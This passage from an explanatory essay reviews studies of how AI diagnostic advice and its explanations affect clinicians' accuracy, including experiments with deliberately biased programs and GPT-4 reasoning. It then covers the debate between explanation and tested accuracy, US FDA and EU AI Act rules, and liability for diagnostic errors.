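A faithful explanation does not always help clinicians. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without a program and six with one. The researchers had deliberately biased the program in three of those six. One biased version predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

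Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the program. Without the program, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time, and the table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased program | -11.3 | -9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased program, and this difference could be due to chance (the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, heatmaps for the age-biased program highlighted bones instead of lungs, because bone density indicates age. A clinician had to notice this, work out what it meant and then reject the prediction. A heatmap shows where the evidence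 came from but not how the program used it, so the result might not apply to explanations in words.

Explanations added little in another imaging test, even though the program was not biased. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the program's predictions, and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but the further gain was not statistically significant.

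Written explanations looked more promising in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or its step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The list of five did not significantly improve accuracy.

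Spitzer and colleagues' figures for wrong advice do not support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct a model's errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with the reasoning and 30.6% with the diagnosis alone. Part of the benefit of the reasoning probably came from GPT-4 being right more often, in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. In cases where all three advice formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning brought no significant benefit.

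The list of five did worst when the advice was wrong. When GPT-4's first choice and explanation were both wrong, 80% of the radiologists' diagnoses matched that first choice. Some of the radiologists may have made the same mistake unaided, and GPT-4 was wrong in only a handful of the 20 cases. Doctors have long used a differential to avoid settling too early on one disease, but a ranked list from a program may not have that effect.

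*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern in advice drawn from several kinds of data. Explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but the share who overrode wrong advice was about the same with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). Explanations seem to make people more willing to accept advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

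*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diseases in which explanations made lay people more likely to accept a program's mistakes, while experienced doctors resisted those mistakes better. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, five physicians rated some models' answers to patients' questions clearly above others, but ten lay people liked them all about equally. A persuasive but wrong explanation is therefore most likely to mislead patients who use a chatbot alone.

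### Checkable reasons or tested accuracy

Shortliffe, who wrote MYCIN, was still arguing for explanations more than forty years later. In 2018 he and the physician Martin Sepúlveda published an essay in *JAMA* with six requirements for programs that advise doctors. Robeznieks, in *6 keys to improve AI for treatment choices*, gives the first as "No black boxes", meaning that the user must understand the basis of any advice. The other five require a program to save time, be easy to use, anticipate what doctors will ask, respect their expertise and have a strong scientific foundation.

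Explanations can help doctors catch a program that is accurate on average but dangerous for a particular group. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It rated people with asthma as low-risk. They did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, so using the prediction to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. The network's overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem, but a doctor who saw that it counted asthma as a favourable sign would object.

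The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that tested accuracy should come before explanation. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) sets out this argument before disputing it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know exactly how lithium steadies a patient's mood. They accept both drugs because the drugs work. London therefore called a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate programs "a lethal prejudice". Doctors also often recognise a disease first and find the reasons afterwards, and a plausible theory can be wrong. Surgeons long removed the whole breast and the muscle beneath it because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well.

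Defenders of London's view can also answer the asthma example. The network correctly predicted deaths under the care that patients usually received. Using it for a different decision would be a mistake, and a test on that decision would have exposed the problem without anyone looking inside the network. But someone has to think of testing asthma patients separately, and a readable model makes this more likely.

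Hatherley and colleagues reply that the benefit of accurate output depends on what doctors do with it, and doctors may not use a program they distrust because they cannot understand it. They argue that a less accurate program that doctors understand might then do more good. The Nairobi trial supports the claim that accurate output is not enough by itself, since officers often ignored warnings that a panel considered sound. It gives less support to the idea that explanations are the remedy. Doctors neglected DXplain and QMR, though both gave explanations, and many now use chatbots whose workings nobody fully understands.

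The comparison with drugs has a different weakness. Regulators approve a drug for a stated condition after trials that measure patient outcomes, and the drug stays the same afterwards. Doctors use a language model for any condition, and its developer may replace it within months. London's standard, applied strictly, would require good evidence for each use, which few diagnostic programs have.

Hatherley and colleagues also distinguish an explanation, which describes how somebody reached a judgment, from a justification, which shows why the judgment is a good one. A language model's reasons can fail as an explanation and still be useful as a justification. If the model cites a new murmur, the doctor can listen for it, and if it cites an article, the doctor can read it. But the doctor cannot infer from these checks that the model considered everything it should have, or that its next answer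 will be equally sound. Checkable reasons are useful, but they do not adequately replace evidence of accuracy, because clinicians often miss errors even when given the reasons.

### American rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include diagnostic software. The agency published a draft policy on software in 1987 and revised it in 1989. The draft would have exempted programs that allowed "competent human intervention", meaning a professional could judge the output before it affected the patient. The FDA never finalized the policy and withdrew it in 2005, but in practice the agency left programs such as DXplain and QMR alone. In 1997 a group of professional societies, with QMR's Randolph Miller as a lead author, recommended that hospitals oversee most clinical software and that the FDA concentrate on the riskiest products.

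Congress put a similar idea into law in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets the Act, under which software is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines. It must support a health professional's decisions or make recommendations to them. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

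A program like MYCIN would probably qualify. A program that read the X-rays in Jabbour's study would not, because it analyses images, and neither would a symptom checker for patients, because its user is not a professional. Whether software counts as a device also depends on its maker's intended use, so a general chatbot that nobody sells for diagnosis can stay outside these rules, even if doctors use it to diagnose.

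In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. A program qualified only if it offered more than one option and doctors did not use it for time-critical decisions. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, said the law contained no such limits, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. The FDA defended its position in January 2025, when it rejected a petition against it. A year later, according to National Law Review, the agency relaxed several of the same points.

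The new guidance, of 6 January 2026, drops the reference to time-critical decisions. It also allows a program to give a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term that the FDA does not define, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes. The FDA allows this through enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not intend to apply the device rules to such a program even if they cover it. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the guidance also no longer strictly rules out risk scores. The FDA's commissioner presented the changes as a way to promote innovation in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) observes that the text does not mention AI and that the agency asked for no public comment on it.

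The condition about reviewing the basis remains, and it is hard to apply to language models. A model can always write out reasons for a recommendation, but the tests of faithfulness suggest that those reasons may not reflect what produced it. If the basis means the patient's findings and the published evidence, a doctor can review it. The law also depends on whether the software is intended to allow this review, not on whether doctors catch its mistakes, and Jabbour's results show that doctors can miss mistakes even when they have explanations to review.

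The FDA has begun to consider separate rules for devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. Its August discussion paper, FDA (2026), asks for views on how to assess these devices' risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. It proposes rating a device by how independently it acts and how serious the results of a wrong output would be. On these scales, a program that suggests diagnoses for a doctor to consider would rank below one that orders treatment itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a business lobby's response, supports the two scales but wants them refined. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. This approach depends less on explanations than the Cures Act does, because it considers the effects of a wrong output.

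### European rules

The European Union has no equivalent exemption for software whose basis a doctor can review. Under its medical device rules, software that provides information for diagnosis generally needs certification by an outside body. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes AI that needs such certification as high-risk, which brings additional duties. It also lists some uses as high-risk whether or not they need certification, including sorting emergency patients by urgency.

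Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable training data, keep technical records and logs, and achieve appropriate accuracy. They must give users enough information to interpret the output, and they must design the system so that people can oversee and override it. The Act specifically requires makers to enable those people to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a program, although the experiments with clinicians suggest that awareness may not be enough.

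These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a certified program such as Prof. Valmed remains subject to the medical device rules.

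### Who answers for an error

Courts have decided few cases about diagnostic AI, so liability mostly depends on general negligence rules. In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. Suppose a program ranks a strained muscle as the most likely diagnosis for a patient with chest pain, and the doctor sends the patient home with a torn aorta. If a careful doctor would have ordered a scan, the program's advice is a weak defence.

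A doctor who dismisses a program's warning of a torn aorta is not negligent for that alone, and may have had a good reason. But the record will show the warning, and the patient's lawyer will ask what the reason was. Doctors who expect that question may feel pressure to follow advice they doubt. If programs become accurate and common enough, courts may also treat consulting one as part of the standard of care.

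A patient can also sue the program's maker, but this is harder. American courts have not always treated software as a product, and it is easier to sue over a defective product than over careless advice. The maker can also argue that the doctor made the decision. The Cures Act may strengthen that argument, because it exempts a program on the assumption that the doctor reviews its advice independently. A program that displays its reasons may therefore shift blame towards the doctor, even if those reasons do little to help them find the error.

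European law is becoming more favourable to patients who sue makers. A new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, and member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. A court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely.

American hospitals and doctors want to move responsibility in the same direction. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reported in October that provider groups were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is strong where the fault lies in the model, since a maker can run it on thousands of cases, but weaker where the fault depends on local patients or on how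 staff use the program, which a hospital is better able to check. A hospital's records were needed to expose the failures of Epic's sepsis model. An individual doctor, who sees one patient at a time, could hardly have measured them.
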